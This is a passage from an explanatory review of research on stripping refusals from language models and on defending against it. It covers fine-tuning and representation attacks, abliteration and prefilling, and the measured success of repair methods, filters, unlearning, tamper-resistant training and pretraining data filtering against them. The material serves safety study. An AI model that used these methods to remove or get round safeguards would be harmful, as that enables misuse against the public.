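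Mistral is the exception, with SFT repair beating SSRD in all four cases. The gaps of 4 to 7 points amount to only two to four answers out of 50, though, and SFT lowered accuracy by about 2 points. SSRD can only push a model back toward its original representations, and the original Mistral already answered most harmful questions. After the ten-example LoRA attack, SSRD made no measurable difference to Mistral.

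A customer whose model has been repaired can attack it again. Gong and colleagues simulated three rounds of attack and repair, each time fine-tuning the models with LoRA on ten harmful examples and then applying SSRD. The attacks gradually became less effective, and SSRD kept restoring refusals without much loss of accuracy in most cases, again except on Mistral. But they used the ten-example attack, which SSRD had completely reversed on Llama, rather than the 100-example version, which it had only partly reversed.

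They also did not test an attacker who knows about the repair and trains against it. Lee and colleagues tested such an attacker against a different method, which removes the two strongest components of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. That method restored refusals after short attacks on four models, but on Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who spread the change over more components defeated it. SSRD works differently and might hold up better, but repeating the same attack three times doesn't show whether it would.

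### When harmless training weakens refusals

Repair also matters for customers who mean no harm, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the three main models on 1,000 harmless mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning raised Llama's ASR from 2 to 10%, which is four more harmful answers out of 50, and Mistral's from 64 to 90%. LoRA had the same effect on Llama and a smaller one on Mistral, and slightly lowered Beaver's ASR.

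SSRD returned the fully fine-tuned Llama to an ASR of 2%, and the model kept 5.1 of the 5.6 points it had gained on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The Llama fine-tuned with LoRA kept 1.6 of 1.9 points. Mistral also kept its gains, but its safety did not recover properly, and in the LoRA case SSRD raised its ASR from 80% to 86%.

In its account of the single-request attack, Microsoft advises anyone who adapts a model to retest its safety along with its abilities. The mathematics results show why this advice also applies when the training data is harmless.

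### Was the comparison fair?

SFT re-alignment is meant to restore refusals, but it instead removed most of them from the mathematics-tuned Llama. It raised ASR to about 61%, which is 58.7 points above the original model, and cut the GSM8K score from 28.7% to 8.9%.

The other results follow the same pattern. Llama ended between 61 and 67% after SFT repair in all six cases, whether it started at 10, 42 or 90%. Mistral always ended between 75 and 78%, and Beaver between 55 and 63%, apart from one case where the three runs varied widely. The repair training seems to have set each model's final level, almost regardless of what had happened to the model before. Llama's final level was far less safe than the original model's.

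The 1,000 answers come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where a "safe" answer isn't necessarily a refusal. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had models from the Alpaca family write the answers, then labelled each question-answer pair safe if it posed no risk in any of 19 categories. Some safe answers refuse, but in one published example, a user asks how to bribe an official. The "safe" answer warns that bribery is illegal, suggests legal ways to settle the case and recommends a lawyer. *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked the dataset's labels against a different safety standard and reports that some borderline answers contain neutrally worded facts that could help someone do harm.

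Gong and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,000 answers were refusals. If many were like the bribery answer, the training may have taught Llama to answer requests it would previously have refused. Later work makes this inference plausible. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted alarming words into harmless requests so that an intact Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of them, then trained it to give the ordinary, harmless answers. Afterwards it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests in a separate test. When they instead put the same words together at the end of each request, it failed to refuse only 5%. They attribute this to the model learning to discount words in a predictable place.

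The repair training may also simply have been too aggressive. The loss of mathematical ability points that way, and both explanations could be true.

Either way, we can learn little from these results about how well SFT repairs a model when the example answers are plain refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that preference training with DPO repaired models better than SFT. They suggest that a model trained by imitation tends to learn the wording of safe answers instead of a general preference for safety. But their repair data was also designed to teach answers that were helpful as well as harmless.

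A different group, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), got very good results from imitation with one short refusal in *Safety at One Shot*. They chose the refusal from 256 candidates by searching for the one that best restored the original model's behaviour. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, training on this refusal brought Llama-3.1-8B from 95.5% to 0, Mistral-7B v0.3 from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen-2.5-7B from 98.8% to 10.0%. All three models ended below their original rates, although SSRD had struggled with an earlier version of Mistral.

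Repairing models with the single refusal also preserved what they had learned from harmless data. Training on conversation summaries had raised Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 1.5% to 30.9%. The repair lowered it to 0% and left the summarisation score unchanged at 71.3. The model was not simply refusing everything, since that would have made its other scores collapse.

SSRD needs no example answers, but this is a smaller advantage than the 2025 comparison suggests, because one well-chosen refusal can be enough to repair a model. Zhang, He and colleagues also tested their repair on a real closed model, whereas Gong and colleagues had only simulated one. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on harmless database queries had raised its ASR from 0 to 12.4%. Ten safety examples, the minimum the fine-tuning service accepted, brought it back to 0.

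## Do filters, unlearning or newer safeguards stop these attacks?

A provider can repair a fine-tuned model with SSRD or a similar method, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on safeguards it builds in before release.

### Filters

A safety filter is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Any developer can run one over the pre-training corpus. The provider of a closed model can also screen users' questions, the examples they upload for fine-tuning, and the model's answers.

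Gong and colleagues tested four filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, Meta's LlamaGuard and LlamaGuard-3, and a small classifier called GPTFuzz. On safe text, the filters were usually right more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's filter caught most of the harmful text that stood in for a pre-training corpus, but did much worse on harmful requests and answers. GPTFuzz did well only on harmful answers, and both versions of LlamaGuard did poorly on all three kinds of harmful text.

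The corpus samples came from two collections of hateful and abusive online posts. A filter that detects such posts may miss a dangerous passage in a virology paper, so developers can't infer much from this part of the test about filtering out dangerous knowledge.

The researchers then ran the two harmful training sets, HS and SA, through OpenAI's filter and LlamaGuard. From each set, they took ten examples that passed both filters and fine-tuned the models on them with LoRA. The table compares the resulting rise in ASR, in percentage points, with the rise from the original ten-example sets.

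| Model | HS, original ten | HS, ten that passed | SA, original ten | SA, ten that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 88.7 | 63.3 | 6.0 | 21.3 |
| Beaver | 38.7 | 34.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Mistral | 24.7 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Ten examples that had passed two filters raised Llama's ASR from 2% to about 65%. With HS, filtering reduced the attack's effect on Llama by less than a third. With SA, the examples that passed did more damage than the original ten, so the filters did not reliably catch the most damaging ones. The paper doesn't report what share of the harmful examples the filters caught.

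These filters date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may catch more, but greater accuracy wouldn't solve every problem. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues point out in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) that privacy rules or contracts may stop a provider from inspecting all of its customers' data, and that customers can disguise harmful examples. In the NDSS study, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems also weakened refusals, and even a perfect filter would have found nothing to remove from that data.

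### Detoxification

Detoxification tries to remove harmful content or behaviour from a finished model. Gong and colleagues tested three methods. DINM, a form of model editing, finds the layer where the model's activations differ most between safe and unsafe answers, and changes that layer so that the model gives safe answers instead of unsafe ones. The other two are forms of machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose something it has learned. SOUL does this with an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. The method published with WMDP, a set of test questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and tries to leave its other activations unchanged.

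The researchers then attacked the detoxified models, either by fine-tuning on ten HS examples or with SSRA, their attack on representations. The table gives ASR in per cent, with each model's original rate in brackets.

| Model | Method | After detoxification | After fine-tuning | After SSRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2) | DINM | 0 | 91 | 27 |
| | SOUL | 4 | 85 | 13 |
| | WMDP | 4 | 95 | 73 |
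| Beaver (40) | DINM | 24 | 79 | 37 |
| | SOUL | 32 | 83 | 52 |
| | WMDP | 40 | 78 | 53 |
| Mistral (64) | DINM | 8 | 82 | 12 |
| | SOUL | 34 | 64 | 25 |
| | WMDP | 68 | 79 | 77 |

DINM cut Mistral's ASR from 64% to 8%, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples then raised it to 82%. After the same fine-tuning, detoxified Llama's ASR was 82.7 to 92.7 percentage points above the original model's. Without detoxification, the ten examples had raised it by 88.7 points, so detoxification made almost no difference to the attack.

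Mistral did better after SOUL. Fine-tuning returned it to its original 64%, whereas an untreated Mistral reached 89%. Models treated with DINM or SOUL also partly resisted SSRA. Mistral resisted most clearly after DINM, staying at 12% and losing little accuracy. Llama's 13% after SOUL is weaker evidence of resistance, because its accuracy fell by almost 20 points and the three runs differed widely, which suggests that the attack broke the model.

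Gong and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the models' existing safety training. A well-aligned model rarely produces harmful text, so the unlearning loss starts low and the method has little to correct. They also blame small, uniform datasets (SOUL used 200 samples) and the difficulty of defining exactly what a model should forget.

The WMDP method is meant to remove knowledge, but ASR measures only willingness to answer. A model that had forgotten how to grow a dangerous virus could still score as harmful by giving a useless answer. The 95% for Llama after WMDP therefore shows that unlearning didn't protect the refusals. To find out whether the knowledge survived, the researchers would have had to check whether the attacked model answered questions on hazardous subjects correctly.

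### Safeguards designed for open weights

Some newer methods train the model to resist tampering. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. At each step, it runs a short attack on a copy of the model, measures how strongly the attacked copy still favors refusals over harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to strengthen that preference. The aim is to make the refusals hard for an attacker to train away.

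SEAM tries to make harmful training damage the model. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g₂ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A small training step of size η towards harmful answers changes the ordinary loss by about

−η (g₁ · g₂).

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes g₁ · g₂ negative and the change positive. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary text.

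TAR and SEAM are designed to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights doesn't have to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own versions of both and tried two simpler attacks: abliteration, an edit that removes a model's refusal direction, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets it continue.

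On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the two attacks together raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B from 13% to 86% when the model had neither safeguard. The ASR rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 28% with TAR. Almost all of the effect came from the edit.

These figures are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer. With a single version, chosen using a separate set of requests, ASR on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

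TAR may be weaker than it appears. In another comparison in the same paper, with a different set-up, the edit reached 83% against TAR on the same model and benchmark. On the HarmBench requests, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search. TAR also damaged the model so much that few people would choose to use it. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, was 68.0% for the ordinary model, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR.

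As a partial remedy, the researchers proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the edit during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited copy. On a small Gemma 3 model, ART cut the edit's attack success rate from 93% to 49%, although the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still reached 77%. Combining ART with TAR brought the rate to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. An attacker could choose the edit, so the combined defence still failed on about two requests in three.

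### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A second version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

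The filtered models scored near chance on questions about hazardous biology that required them to judge each answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text taught the filtered models no hazardous biology, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

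This is the best evidence so far for a safeguard that survives tampering, but it has considerable limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. None of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

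Filtering also seems to limit a model's harmful knowledge but not its general willingness to cause harm. When earlier researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to help with a virus, but can be abusive or compliant without them. Their method would therefore do little about many of the requests in the NDSS test, such as those for hate speech.

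Two later papers extended this idea, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. This slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest models, measured in compute, and filtering worked better as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added training steps that push a model away from medical text during pre-training. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one protected by filtering alone.

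*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) reports less encouraging results for models trained on protein sequences with all viral proteins left out. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing power.

The other paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), challenges *Deep Ignorance* directly. It starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model behaviour. For example, a tiny model whose output is a × b gives the same output with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model learns about 50 times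 faster. An attacker can rescale parts of a real model's attention weights in a similar way, without any training.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to the published *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them on hazardous-biology questions. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly with rescaling and 58.5% without it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once they account for scaling.

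That goes beyond what the experiment supports. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, but this gap is uncertain because each had only three runs. The experiment also rescaled only the filtered model to make it learn faster, whereas a fair comparison would look for the best scaling of both. Training for 293 updates on test questions is also a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific text. The result does show that an attacker may be able to relearn a subject faster than a standard fine-tuning test suggests, so developers shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

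### Testing the stripped model before release

A developer that can't prevent the removal of refusals can still test what its model would do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the 120-billion-parameter version for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to near zero while preserving its abilities. Then they trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking challenges.

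On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

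Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, which the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly every internal test. It was generally a little better at biology than other open-weight models, but the researchers hadn't given those models the same training and so probably underestimated them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model stayed below "High", and OpenAI released the original gpt-oss.

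The study also cast doubt on light filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of the relevant text, which may explain why their results were so different.

### Deciding whether to release in late 2026

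The case for publishing weights is serious. Users can adapt an open-weight model and run it privately, and researchers can study its internals. Most of the experiments on refusals described here would have been impossible without public weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that publishing some models could enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. It also holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include malicious fine-tuning.

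In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It also advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

Open-weight models have improved a great deal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, with 12 other models on a test of molecular biology. Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and the weakest of the 13 models answered 43.2%. A score of 33% beats the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions in their own fields. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, so it doesn't show that any of these models could guide someone through making a weapon.

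In the company's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those rates are for the model as released, and the attacks covered here try to remove its refusals. Filters on Beam's pre-training data removed sexual content and personal data, but the company plans to add filters for specific harms in later models.

Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning that it adds no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam wouldn't take the other 12 models away from anyone. But each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any single one standing out, and advised developers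 to judge absolute risk as well. A developer that relies only on the comparison could approve every release in such a series, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
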